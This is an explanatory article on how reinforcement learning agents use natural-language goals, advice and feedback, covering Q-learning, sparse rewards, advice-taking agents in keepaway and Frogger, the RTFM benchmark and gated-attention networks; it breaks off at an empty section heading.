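# How reinforcement learning agents learn from natural-language instructions, advice and feedback

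## What instructions, advice and feedback give a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it comes to favour actions that bring more reward. The method has produced programs that play Atari games and Go, and AI companies now use it to train language models. But a single number conveys little information, whereas someone teaching a friend to drive can say where to turn and what went wrong at the last junction. Researchers have long wanted machines to learn from this kind of teaching. In 1959 John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker", a program that would learn from what people told it, as Najar and Chetouani recount in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (2020).

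### The agent, its world and its reward

A board of 9 by 9 squares can illustrate the vocabulary. It has a red, a blue and a green goal square, and several squares of lava. The agent can move up, down, left or right. An attempt, called an "episode", ends when the agent steps on a goal square or lava, or after 25 moves. In *ACTRCE*, Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained agents on this board, a version of KrazyGrid World, to pursue goals stated in English. They simplified it from Krazy World, which has eight kinds of tile, including ice, teleporters and locks that open only with a key (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018, *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*).

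The state is the situation at a given moment, which here means the layout of the board and the agent's position on it. An action is one of the four moves. The policy, π(a | s), is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and gives the probability of each action a in each state s. For now, the task is always to reach the red square, and the reward is 1 for arriving there and 0 for every other move.

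Agents usually give later rewards less weight. They multiply a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every move after the first, and the sum of these discounted rewards is the return. If γ is 0.9 and the red square is six moves away, walking straight there earns a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The action value, Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. A first step towards the red square has an action value of about 0.59. A first step in the wrong direction adds two moves, so its value is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. An agent with accurate action values can take the move with the highest value at every square, without planning further ahead.

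At the start it has no accurate values and must estimate them. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, corrects an estimate after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward for the move, s′ is the state it led to, a′ ranges over the moves available there, and the learning rate α scales the correction. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one, which adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best next move.

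A deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to produce these estimates. It also keeps a replay buffer, a store of past moves, each with its state, action, reward and next state. Training draws random samples from the buffer, so the agent can learn from the same experience many times. Designers can also change the stored records. In hindsight relabelling, they record a failed attempt as a success at the goal the agent actually reached.

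### Many goals, one policy

An agent with one fixed task has no use for an instruction. Give it a goal space G, the set of all goals it may receive, and the goal g becomes a second input to the policy, now π(a | s, g). The training objective, which *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes out in full, is the expected return across all those goals:

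J(π) = E [ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, g, aₜ) ]

E averages over the goals the designers draw from G, the starting states, and the actions the policy picks. The reward now depends on the goal g, so moving onto the blue square earns 1 under one goal and 0 under another.

A goal can take any form that comes with a test for success. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) gave a robot arm positions in space as goals. Chan and colleagues gave their grid agent sentences such as "Reach red goal". This goal is atomic, meaning that it has no logical parts. A longer version of their task adds compositional goals, such as "Reach red goal and Avoid any lava".

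If the designers choose each of the three colours as the target equally often, a policy that ignores the sentence and always heads for red succeeds at most a third of the time, because the attempt ends at the first goal square the agent touches. More practice won't raise that figure, because the sentence is the only source of information about which colour is the target.

### Why a rare reward teaches so little

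A reward that comes only with success is called a sparse reward. If an untrained agent, moving at random, reaches the right square once in 1,000 attempts, the other 999 earn no reward. While every Q-learning estimate is still zero, a move with no reward produces a correction of α × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0, so a failed attempt leaves the estimates unchanged.

The one success does not help much either. With α at 0.1, it raises the value of the final move from 0 to 0.1 and leaves all the earlier moves of that attempt at zero. The next time the agent passes through the preceding square, the value there rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.009. The agent also has about a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of seeing no success at all in 1,000 attempts. A replay buffer helps somewhat, but only if it contains a success. Chan and colleagues tried buffers of 5,000 and 10,000 entries. If attempts run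 the full 25 moves, the larger buffer holds 400 attempts, and at these made-up odds it would contain no success about two times in three.

These odds are made up, but on the real board, with either three or six lava squares, their DQN failed to learn without a teacher's words. Andrychowicz and colleagues found the same problem in a puzzle where the agent must flip switches until they match a target pattern. DQN could solve it with up to 13 switches, which have 8,192 possible patterns. Forty switches have more than a trillion, too many for even clever exploration to search. Designers can give partial rewards for progress, but getting these right takes expertise. One team needed five carefully weighted terms to teach a robot to stack one brick on another.

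Language models face the same difficulty. GRPO, a common training method, samples a group of answers to one problem and reinforces each according to how far its reward exceeds the group's average. If every answer fails, all the rewards equal the average, so the model gets no update from that group. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when a small model practises programming problems with four answers per group. They found that 83% of answers earned no reward and 74% of groups gave no learning signal. If failures were independent, all four answers would have failed in only about 47% of groups. The failures therefore cluster, presumably on problems the model cannot yet solve at all, where it most needs to learn. Larger models face this difficulty too, on harder tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter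 model being trained to fix bugs in real software. Only about 5% of its attempts passed any test, and the final reward could not show which of about ten commands had mattered.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a small language model on a path-finding puzzle that it had never solved, with ten branches of ten steps each. They tried four training algorithms, three of which aim to extract more from each attempt or to diversify the attempts, but the model's reward stayed at zero with all four. Mixing in easier puzzles worked without any change to the algorithm, but only if the easier puzzles resembled the hard one. Puzzles with five branches of five steps helped, while those with two branches of five steps or five branches of two steps did not. In one test, a helper model supplied non-zero signals on roughly half the steps, and the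 learner still failed. A sentence can likewise hold more information than a number and still not help, if the information is not of a kind that the learner can use.

### Four uses of words

People who talk to a learner may set a goal, recommend an action, describe the world or judge an attempt. These appear on the grid as follows.

| Use | Example | When it arrives | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
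| Set a goal | "Reach the red goal" | Before the first move | Which outcomes earn a reward |
| Recommend an action | "Go left here" | Before a choice, or before training as a general rule | How likely the agent is to take that action |
| Describe the world | "Lava ends the attempt" | Usually before the attempt | What the agent expects its moves to lead to |
| Judge an attempt | "You turned up too early" | After a move or a whole attempt | How the agent rates what it did, and so what it tries next |

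Unlike the rest, the goal is something the task is incomplete without. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) calls such problems language-conditional, and uses the term language-assisted for learning where the agent could in principle manage without the words. Without "Reach the red goal", the agent is stuck at one success in three. If it isn't told "Lava ends the attempt", it can still find out by walking into lava and losing some attempts. In the original Krazy World it would keep losing attempts this way, since the colours and the rules can change with every new board.

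Recommendations and judgements both concern particular actions but differ in timing. Najar and Chetouani call words about a coming action guidance and words about a past one feedback. They divide feedback into evaluative feedback, which only grades the action ("that was a bad move"), and corrective feedback, which also supplies the right one. An example from *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), "You should have carried over the tens term", is corrective. On a board with four possible moves, "bad move" leaves three candidates, while "you should have gone left" leaves one.

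The wording of feedback does not determine how long its effect lasts. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field by this duration. When a language model reads a comment in the middle of a task, such as a note that its third step contains an error, the comment redirects that attempt but leaves the model's weights unchanged. If engineers put the same comment into training data, it changes the weights and therefore all the model's later behaviour.

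### Fixing one choice or informing many

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the question of whether it is better to tell a learner what to do or how things are. The paper uses "instruction" more narrowly than most of the field, for a sentence that names one specific action. On the grid, that would be advice like "go left", not a goal like "reach the red square".

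Their setting is a guide who helps tourists to pick mushrooms. There are nine kinds, from three colours and three textures. Each feature has a value, and a mushroom is worth the sum of its features. A tourist comes to a patch of three mushrooms and picks one. The guide may give an instruction ("take the spotted red one") or a description ("blue is worth −2"). A tourist who will visit H patches in all, with only the first one known to the guide, gets this much out of a sentence on average:

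U = (1/H) × reward in the present patch + (1 − 1/H) × expected reward in a future patch

When H is 1, only the present patch counts, but when H is 4, three quarters of the weight falls on patches nobody has seen yet.

Nine kinds of mushroom make 84 possible patches of three, and the spotted red one grows in 28 of them. In the other 56, the instruction doesn't help, and a tourist who takes it literally picks at random. Even where the spotted red one grows, the patch may contain a better mushroom. The warning about blue mushrooms is relevant in 64 of the 84 patches, since each of those has at least one. This is consistent with simulations by Sumers and colleagues, in which instructions earned the highest possible average for a single patch, with descriptions close behind, and descriptions did better as the number of patches grew.

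People seem to sense this. In an experiment, 99 participants chose sentences from menus, mostly picking instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and descriptions when there were more. The sentences also sped up ordinary reinforcement learning. Over 25 picks, an agent with no help lost 12.14 points of reward compared with perfect play. An agent that took one sentence from a participant literally lost 10.23. An agent that also reasoned about why the guide would choose that sentence, knowing how many patches lay ahead, lost 9.42. Such an agent can draw a general lesson even from an instruction, because a sensible guide recommends the spotted red mushroom only if its features are valuable.

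The mix changes again when the teacher can watch the learner and type freely. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), an earlier paper by the same lead author, 104 pairs of people played a teaching game. Evaluative messages appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptive ones in 34%, and messages that named the action to take in 6%, so a system that accepts only commands would have missed most of what the teachers wrote. Commands were probably rare because the right action was a whole path, which is hard to put into words. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and move to praise as the learner improved.

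The mushroom result only partly applies to the grid. "Go left" is still right only on certain squares of one layout, while "lava ends the attempt" is true next to every lava square on every board. But each mushroom is a separate choice, so a tourist who knows the values can choose without planning, whereas an agent that knows all about lava must still find a route. A learner that plans badly may therefore benefit more from step-by-step instructions than from descriptions. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) distinguishes two ways to use a description, which are to feed it directly to the policy or to build a model of how the world behaves and then plan or train with that model.

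### The grounding problem

None of this helps an agent that cannot connect the words with the board. Learning which objects, events and actions the words refer to is called grounding. Stevan Harnad posed the problem in 1990 using the example of a person who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more Chinese words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) both take up the example. To an untrained grid agent, "Reach red goal" is likewise three arbitrary codes. Reward can teach the agent what they refer to, because after this sentence it comes on only one square of each board, and over many boards those squares are all red. "Avoid any lava" is harder to learn this way because there is no square to reach. Much of the research has made grounding easier than it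 would be with real speakers. Sumers and colleagues assume that the listener already knows what the words mean, and Luketina and colleagues found that most of the work they surveyed used artificial sentences with a simple grammar and a small vocabulary. A longer explanation does not necessarily help either. According to Tayal and colleagues, its usefulness depends on whether the agent can map the words onto its own states, actions and rewards precisely enough to act on them.

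## Advice added to the agent's own choice of actions

The first advice-taking agents avoided the grounding problem by taking advice in a small programming language instead of English. Programmers had already linked each term in the language to the agent's sensors. They still had to decide how far an agent should trust advice that might be wrong. A hard rule, such as "never pass to the goalkeeper", permanently removes an option, whereas advice only shifts the agent's preferences among its actions. Because the agent keeps learning from reward, it can, at least in principle, discover that the adviser was mistaken.

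### Rules inside the value network

Maclin and Shavlik (1994), in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, let a person watch an agent train and advise it at any point. The agent moved around a 7-by-7 grid, collecting rewards and fleeing or killing enemies. According to a student's review, *Paper Review #5* (Gustafson, 2000), an attempt ended when an enemy caught the agent or after 500 steps.

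The lecture slides *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)* (Nandivada, 2000) reproduce two samples of the advice. One is an if-then rule that the agent should move east and then north if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north. The other is a loop in which the agent, when it is surrounded, is near an enemy and has room to push east, should keep pushing and moving east until it can no longer push or is no longer surrounded.

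The agent estimated its action values with a neural network. The inputs described its surroundings, and each output was the value of one action, such as moving east. A compiler turned every piece of advice into extra hidden units, the nodes between the inputs and outputs. For the if-then rule, one new unit took input from "enemy near, west" and "obstacle near, north". With a weight of 4 on each input and a threshold of 6, say, it switched on only if both conditions held, and it then raised the value of moving east. The second move required some memory, so another unit took input from the previous step and raised the value of moving north if the rule had applied then and the agent had moved east.

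These new weights are ordinary network weights, so Q-learning keeps correcting them after every move. This can make a roughly right rule more exact and gradually remove the effect of a bad one.

Nandivada reports that agents without advice trained for 3,000 attempts and averaged a total reward of 1.32. Others trained for 1,000 attempts, received one of four pieces of advice, and trained for 2,000 more, averaging between 1.72 and 2.01 depending on the advice. The effects matched the content of the advice. Advice about eliminating enemies raised the number captured per attempt from 0.15 to 0.44, and advice about being surrounded raised survival from 32.7 steps to 46.2. Whether the advice came at the start, after 1,000 attempts or after 2,000 made little difference to the final reward. Gustafson objected that the added units need training themselves and might need more experience than they save.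 Since both groups trained for 3,000 attempts in total, that does not seem to have happened here.

A longer paper, *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996), reports that a second round of advice improved the agent further, and that the method beat a naive way of using the same advice. But the adviser had to write code and could use only terms that a programmer had defined, such as "near" and "surrounded".

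### From English to rules for robot soccer

Ten years later, Shavlik joined a group that wanted people to give such advice in English. Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, used keepaway, a training game in the RoboCup soccer simulator. Three keepers try to hold on to the ball in a 20-by-20-metre square while two takers try to win it. The attempt ends when a taker gets the ball or the ball leaves the square. Only the keeper with the ball makes a learned choice, either to hold it or to pass to one of two teammates. The keepers earn a constant reward for every moment they keep possession, so the value of an action is how long the attempt is expected to last after it.

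They planned to use a parser to translate English into CLang, a formal language in which RoboCup coaches instruct their teams, and then give the CLang rules to the learner as advice.

For the parser, the group took 500 CLang statements from the 2003 RoboCup Coach Competition and wrote an English version of each. The simplest of their parsers rewrites a sentence piece by piece. Take "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10." One rewriting rule turns "player 2 has the ball" into the condition (bowner our {2}), where "bowner" means the owner of the ball. A second turns "pass to player 10" into the action (pass {10}). A third attaches the action to player 2, and a fourth joins condition and action into a complete CLang rule:

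((bowner our {2}) (do our {2} (pass {10})))

A program called SILT learned these rewriting rules from the paired sentences. Trained on 90% of the pairs and tested on the rest, it translated about a third of the new sentences entirely correctly and most of the others mostly correctly. A mostly correct translation can still reverse the advice, because CLang distinguishes a recommendation from a warning by a single word, "do" or "dont".

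The learner's half was an "advice unit" that sits beside the learned value function. Whenever a keeper has to choose, the unit checks the condition of each rule against the current positions. If a rule applies, it adds 2.0 to the value of a recommended action or subtracts 2.0 from the value of a discouraged one:

Q(s, a) = learned value(s, a) + advice(s, a)

Kuhlmann and colleagues wrote four rules after watching the keepers train and noticing their faults. They described the rules as first thoughts and did little to tune them. They ran five training trials with each rule and compared these with five trials without advice.

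| Advice | Rule | Effect on how long the keepers kept the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres | Consistently longer |
| Quadrant | Pass to a teammate in another quarter of the square if no opponent is there | Longer |
| Lane | Pass to a teammate if no opponent stands in the triangle between you | Longer, by a smaller margin |
| Edge | Don't pass if you and the teammate are both in the same 5-metre strip along a side | No consistent benefit, though one trial gained |

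The first two rules made the keepers better but did not make them learn faster, which surprised the group. The group also made the task easier for the keepers by giving them all-round vision instead of the simulator's normal 90-degree view, so that the advice unit would never misjudge a condition.

The group tested the parser on English sentences and the learner on CLang rules but reported no run that joined the two, so the keepers never received advice in English, despite the paper's title. In slides for a talk on the project, Kuhlmann and colleagues list the mapping from English to CLang as future work. The experiments therefore support two separate claims, that formal rules can improve a soccer agent and that a program can learn to translate some English into such rules. The parser made at least one error on two thirds of new sentences, so it is hard to guess how well the joined system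 would have done.

### How an agent unlearns a fixed bonus

The advice unit never changes, but the learned part of the sum can compensate for it. Suppose that in some position, holding the ball leads to 9 more seconds of possession, and the Hold rule adds 2 to the sum. The agent compares the total with the outcome and corrects only the learned part. If that part starts at 0 and each correction removes half the error, the first total is 2, the error is 7, and the learned part rises to 3.5. The next total is 5.5, so the learned part rises to 5.25, then to about 6.1, and settles at 7. The total is then 9, the correct value, and the bonus has no further effect.

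Now suppose passing is worth 10 in the same position, so the advice to hold is bad. Early on, with both learned parts at 0, the agent prefers to hold, by 2 to 0. If it tries passing often enough, it will learn that passing is worth 10 and pass despite the advice. The bonus matters most at the beginning, when it determines which actions the agent tries.

A bonus that fades out in this way should speed up learning without changing the final level of performance, but Kuhlmann and colleagues saw nearly the reverse in keepaway. One possible reason is that the keepers did not find the best policy unaided, and early advice steered them to a better one. Another is that the Quadrant rule supplied lasting information that the learner could not observe. The learner described each position by 13 numbers, such as the distances between players and the angles between passes and takers, which stay the same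 if the whole scene rotates. It could not work out from these which quarter of the square a teammate was in, but the advice unit could because it had access to the full state of the game.

Kuhlmann and colleagues consider it a strength that the two parts need not share the same description of the world, but this also limits how well the agent can unlearn bad advice. If a bad rule depends on something the learned part cannot observe, that part can't subtract exactly 2 in the right places. It can only lower its estimate for all the positions that look the same to it. No experiment tested deliberately bad advice, and the slides list "Bad advice can be unlearned" among future enhancements.

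Keepers with two or more pieces of advice usually did better than those with none, but worse than those with a single piece. The researchers suspected that conflicting rules cancel out. For example, if no opponent is within 8 metres and the lane to a teammate is open, the Hold rule adds 2 to the value of holding and the Lane rule adds 2 to the value of passing, so the difference between the two values is the same as it would be without advice.

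### Other ways to weigh advice against experience

A fixed bonus applies even when the agent already values the recommended action highly. In 2005 a team that again included Maclin and Shavlik tried a method without this fault, knowledge-based kernel regression, on keepaway. It treats advice as a soft constraint, a condition that the values should satisfy but may violate at a cost. Their version of the Hold rule applies when the nearest taker is at least 8 metres away:

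Q(hold) ≥ average Q + (distance to the nearest taker − 8)

At regular intervals, the learner refits its value function by minimizing the sum of penalties for complexity, for disagreeing with the outcomes observed so far, and for falling short of the advice. If the average value is 8 and the taker is 11 metres away, the advised value is at least 11. An agent whose experience indicates 12 incurs no advice penalty, so the advice has no effect. If its experience indicates 9, the fit is a compromise that depends on the sizes of the penalties. Over ten runs, keepers with two rules of this kind held the ball longer than keepers without them. When the team gave its own learner a fixed bonus in the style of Kuhlmann and colleagues, performance did not improve, so the benefit of a bonus seems to depend on the learner.

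*Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018) describes a version of the method in which the penalty for ignoring advice shrinks as the agent gains experience. A wrong rule then loses its influence even if no one withdraws it.

Krening's own method, by contrast, lets advice override what the agent has learned. When a teacher says "right", the agent moves right at once, whatever its learned values are. It keeps moving right for a set number of steps, as a pushed object keeps sliding, and then "friction" returns control to ordinary learning. The designer sets the friction by deciding how many seconds the advice should last and multiplying by the number of steps per second. Only this carry-over to later steps expires. The agent stores the advice for every state in which it followed it, and follows it again each time it returns to that state, until the teacher gives different advice there. Reward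 cannot override the stored advice, so an agent told to hold in a state where passing is better will keep holding there.

Krening defends this by arguing that teachers may want a task done their way, and feel frustrated when an agent obeys at first but later goes back to whatever earns the most reward. In her test game, Radiation World, the agent must find an injured person and bring him to the exit. With two words of advice, "down" and "right", each lasting five steps, it took the shortest route from the first attempt, passing next to the radiation, and scored 102 in 10 steps. With four words, it took a safer 12-step route that scored slightly less, 100, but was what a cautious teacher asked for.

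Storing advice so readily can also harm the agent's performance. In one simulation, a program gave advice on a random 20% of steps, and each word of advice stayed in effect for five steps. Some words were still in effect when the agent reached squares beside a wall. It stored them for those squares and kept walking into the wall for many attempts. Its final policy was worse than when each word lasted only one step. Krening argues that a person would quickly notice and correct this. That is plausible for a small game with someone watching, but less so for an agent that trains unattended.

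She compared her agent with one that used policy shaping, in which a teacher's judgements form a second policy alongside the agent's own. In the usual form the agent multiplies the two:

π(a) ∝ P_experience(a) × P_teacher(a)

Suppose the teacher's policy gives passing a probability of 0.8 and holding 0.2. While the agent has no preference of its own, it passes 80% of the time. Once experience leads the agent to give holding a probability of 0.95 and passing 0.05, multiplying the two policies gives 0.19 for holding and 0.04 for passing, so it holds about 83% of the time. Bad advice therefore has less effect as the agent's own preference grows stronger.

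In simulation, Krening's agent learned faster with advice on 20% of steps than the policy-shaping agent did with critiques on 98% of them. In a study, 24 people who were not experts in machine learning also found her agent less frustrating and more intelligent, and it needed less training time. The comparison was not quite even, because her agent received one of four directions, which settles the choice of action, while the other received only a judgment of whether its last move was good or bad. Part of the difference must therefore come from the kind of words used, rather than from how the agents combined them with reward.

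Policy shaping can take fuller sentences as well. Tasrin, Al Nahian and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Reinforcement Learning through Natural Language Guidance*, used the arcade game Frogger, where a frog has to cross eight rows of traffic. They started from 1,935 examples of a game situation, the action a person chose and that person's explanation. One network learned to write advice for any new screen, in the manner of an image-captioning program, and another learned to turn the screen and the advice into scores for the actions. The agent chose by a weighted mixture:

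scores = α × advice scores + (1 − α) × experience scores

The weight α fell by 0.2 every 2,000 attempts and reached zero at around 6,000, which implies it started near 0.6. For the last 4,500 attempts, the agent relied on experience alone. This schedule removes all advice, good or bad, at a preset time, whereas in the multiplied form, the point at which advice stops mattering depends on the agent's own evidence.

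When the agents received frequent rewards for progress, the advised agent quickly learned a decent policy, and an agent without advice took more than 4,000 attempts to catch up. When they received only a reward for reaching the far side (+400) and a penalty for being hit (−20), the unadvised agent learned to stay put to avoid the penalty. The advised agent reached the goal and kept reaching it after the advice stopped. It is less clear whether the language in the advice was responsible, because the unadvised agent had no access to the human examples in any form, and Tasrin and colleagues did not test a network trained on the same situations and actions without the explanations.

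Advice can also be used only to guide exploration. In *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues modified R-MAX, an algorithm that records what each action does in each state. R-MAX assumes that any untried action might bring the maximum reward, so the agent heads for the nearest one. In their variant, the agent heads for the untried action that seems most likely to make progress on the advice. They write the advice in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for what must happen eventually or always, which can express "get the key and then go to the door, and always avoid nails". The agent eventually tries everything within reach and then plans from its records alone. It therefore ends with an optimal policy if actions have predictable results, and a near-optimal one otherwise, however bad the advice is.

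Despite that guarantee, advice can delay learning the best policy. In a room with one key and one door, advice to fetch the key gave the agent a good policy early, but plain R-MAX reached the best policy sooner because it had explored more thoroughly. On ten harder maps, each a row of four rooms full of holes and nails, the agent without advice never reached the last door in 50,000 steps. Advice about keys and doors alone was not enough either, because the agent kept falling into holes. It did best when the advice also covered what to avoid. The method depends on a record of every state, which suits small grids, and on a hand-written estimate of the distance to each object, so here too a programmer has done the grounding in advance.

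### Manuals and written hints

In all these methods except the Frogger agent's, the agent doesn't have to work out when a piece of advice applies, because either the rule contains an explicit condition or the teacher speaks at the right moment. A manual has neither, so the reader has to find the useful sentence among many, most of them irrelevant at any given time. In 2011 S. R. K. Branavan, David Silver and Regina Barzilay tackled this problem in the strategy game Civilization II. Their program consulted the game's official manual as it played, and learned from the scores in simulated games which sentence to use in which situation.

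If an agent is tested on a single game with a single manual, it is hard to tell whether it is reading the manual or has only learned the game. The benchmark RTFM ("Read to Fight Monsters") therefore changes the text with every attempt. The agent receives a small grid with monsters and items, a short statement of the goal, and a document with information on how to achieve it. Two earlier agents for RTFM, txt2π and Reader, take in the whole document at once. txt2π combines the goal, the document and the grid in a single network, while Reader learns a model of the game and uses it to plan.

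Zhang, Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Select-to-Act*, split the document into single sentences, at most 64 of them, and train two policies. A selector picks one sentence, and an executor acts on it for ten steps before the selector picks again. To choose, the selector turns the current state and every sentence into lists of 256 numbers and gives each sentence a score ℓ for how well it fits the state. The probability of picking sentence i is

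π(i | s) = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

With three sentences that score 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Sampling lets the selector try different hints during training. In tests, it always picks the hint with the highest score.

The executor policy learns from the game's reward after each step, plus a small contribution from a reward model, a network trained to predict that reward. The selector policy learns from the total reward predicted for the ten steps that followed its choice. Because that total is unreliable while the executor still performs poorly, the selector also gets a small bonus if the states the agent passed through have numerical representations similar to that of the chosen sentence.

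The table gives the share of games won, averaged over five runs. "Natural" goal statements have more varied wording than "simple" ones, and "shuffled" means the document's sentences are in random order. The last column gives the results for a planner with access to the game's real simulator.

| Setting | txt2π | txt2π, 100 million steps | Reader | Select-to-Act | Planner with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
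| One monster, simple | 38% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| One monster, simple, shuffled | 41% | 68% | 85% | 92% | 97% |
| One monster, natural | 39% | 50% | 79% | 83% | 97% |
| One monster, natural, shuffled | 42% | 50% | 63% | 79% | 97% |
| Two monsters, simple | 9% | 24% | 50% | 60% | 83% |
| Two monsters, simple, shuffled | 9% | 24% | 47% | 55% | 83% |
| Two monsters, natural | 7% | 24% | 24% | 30% | 83% |
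| Two monsters, natural, shuffled | 8% | 24% | 24% | 29% | 83% |

In the easiest setting Select-to-Act only ties with Reader. In the other settings with one monster its runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 15 to 21 points, so a lead of 83% to 79% over five runs means little. The results with two monsters are steadier. Select-to-Act gains 8 to 10 points there with simple wording and 5 or 6 with natural wording, though with natural wording it still loses about seven games in ten. Even after 100 million steps of training, txt2π wins only 24% of games in all four settings with two monsters, and Reader also wins only 24% there when the wording is natural. Perhaps an agent can win about that often without using the document.

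It is uncertain how much of the gain comes from choosing hints. When Zhang and colleagues varied the time between choices, anything from 5 to 20 steps worked about equally well, 40 was slightly worse, and choosing at every step was clearly worse. Keeping the same hint for several steps therefore seems to help. But removing the reward model, which is separate from hint selection, also cut the win rate sharply. They did not test an executor that keeps the reward model but reads all the sentences at once, which would have separated the two effects.

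They also did not include false hints. The selector could learn to avoid a sentence that leads to poor results, but it must always choose one, so the executor has to act on a hint even when none applies.

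## Feeding the instruction into the policy

An agent can do without hints from a manual, but if it has many possible goals, it needs the instruction to know which one to pursue. The policy has to turn the instruction into numbers, combine these with the numbers that describe the image, and use the result to compute a probability for each action. The way it combines them can determine whether the agent learns at all.

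### Gated attention

Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017), in *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*, trained agents in a 3D world built on the shooting game Doom. In each attempt, the agent is placed in a room with five objects and given an instruction such as "Go to the green torch". It receives a first-person image and can turn left, turn right or move forward. It earns a positive reward for reaching the right object and a negative one for reaching any other. The attempt ends when the agent reaches an object or after 30 steps.

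The network first processes the image and the sentence separately. A convolutional network turns the image into 64 feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid over the image, and the number in each cell measures how strongly one visual pattern, such as a patch of green, appears there. The network learns these patterns during training. A recurrent network processes the sentence one word at a time, updating its memory, a list of 256 numbers, after each word. The final list represents the whole sentence.

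Another layer turns that last state, x, into 64 gates, one for each feature map:

gateᵢ = σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The weights wᵢ and bᵢ are learned in training, and the function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Each gate multiplies every cell of its map, so a gate near 1 leaves the map almost unchanged and a gate near 0 almost erases it. The gated maps go to the policy layers, which also keep a memory of earlier images and output a probability for each of the three moves.

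Suppose there are only three maps, which respond to green things, torch shapes and red things. The image shows a green torch, a red torch and a green pillar. For the instruction "green torch", training might produce gates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The table gives the value of each map at each object, before and after gating.

| Map | Gate | Green torch | Red torch | Green pillar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
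| Green | 0.9 | 1 → 0.9 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0.9 |
| Torch shape | 0.9 | 1 → 0.9 | 1 → 0.9 | 0 → 0 |
| Red | 0.1 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 0.1 | 0 → 0 |
| Sum | | 2 → 1.8 | 2 → 1.0 | 1 → 0.9 |

Before gating, the two torches have the same score. After gating, the green torch scores higher, and the policy layers can learn a single rule for all instructions: steer towards the place with the highest values. The instruction "red torch" would swap the first and last gates, and the red torch would score 1.8.

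The usual method at the time was concatenation, which joins the numbers representing the sentence and the image into one list. The next layer first takes weighted sums of this list, so the word "green" contributes the same amount wherever the green object is. Later layers have to learn how words and places interact, whereas gating directly multiplies the image's numbers by numbers computed from the sentence.

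Chaplot and colleagues wrote 70 instructions and held back 15 that paired familiar words in new ways. The table gives the share of attempts that reached the right object.

| Placement of objects | Gated, trained instructions | Gated, new | Concatenated, trained | Concatenated, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: fixed places, in view | 100% | 81% | 100% | 80% |
| Medium: random places, in view | 89% | 75% | 80% | 54% |
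| Hard: random places, perhaps out of view | 83% | 73% | 24% | 12% |

The two networks were almost the same size. Walking up to an object at random would succeed one time in five, so the concatenating agent had learned almost nothing in the hard setting. Chaplot and colleagues found one gate that opened for "pillar" and another that opened for "armor". No single gate opened for every instruction containing "object", which makes sense because the word names no particular shape.

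They also trained the gated network to imitate a program that read the target's position from the game engine. In the hard setting, imitation reached at most 36% on trained instructions, compared with 83% for reinforcement learning. They attributed the difference to exploration. The program turned straight towards targets that the agent could not see, so its demonstrations never showed how to search a room.

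### What each kind of encoder can generalise to

The simplest way to encode an instruction is a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place reserved for that instruction. The agent can carry out a known instruction in a new room, but a new instruction would activate an input that was always zero during training. The code also doesn't represent what "green torch" and "green pillar" have in common.

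An encoder that takes words as input and is trained along with the policy, like the one in the Doom agent, can handle new combinations of words it saw in training, but not new words. Google DeepMind ran into this limit with the first version of SIMA, its game-playing agent, whose sentence encoder covered only the vocabulary of its training data.

Pretrained encoders learn from large collections of text before the agent starts acting, and represent words that occur in similar contexts with similar numbers. Luketina and colleagues give the example of "scorpion" and "spider", which both appear near words like "venomous". An agent that has learned to avoid spiders might therefore avoid scorpions the first time it receives the word. But words that occur in similar contexts can require different actions, as "left" and "right" do, and an agent that treated those two alike would fail.

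Early agents rarely had a chance to use such knowledge, because their instructions came from templates. Hermann and colleagues (2017) used artificial language for their navigation tasks, as did BabyAI (2018), a platform for studying how much training instruction-following agents need. BabyAI's templates could, however, express relations between objects and produce sentences with several clauses. Reinforcement learning took so many attempts that few researchers used instructions written by people.

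### Vision-language-action models

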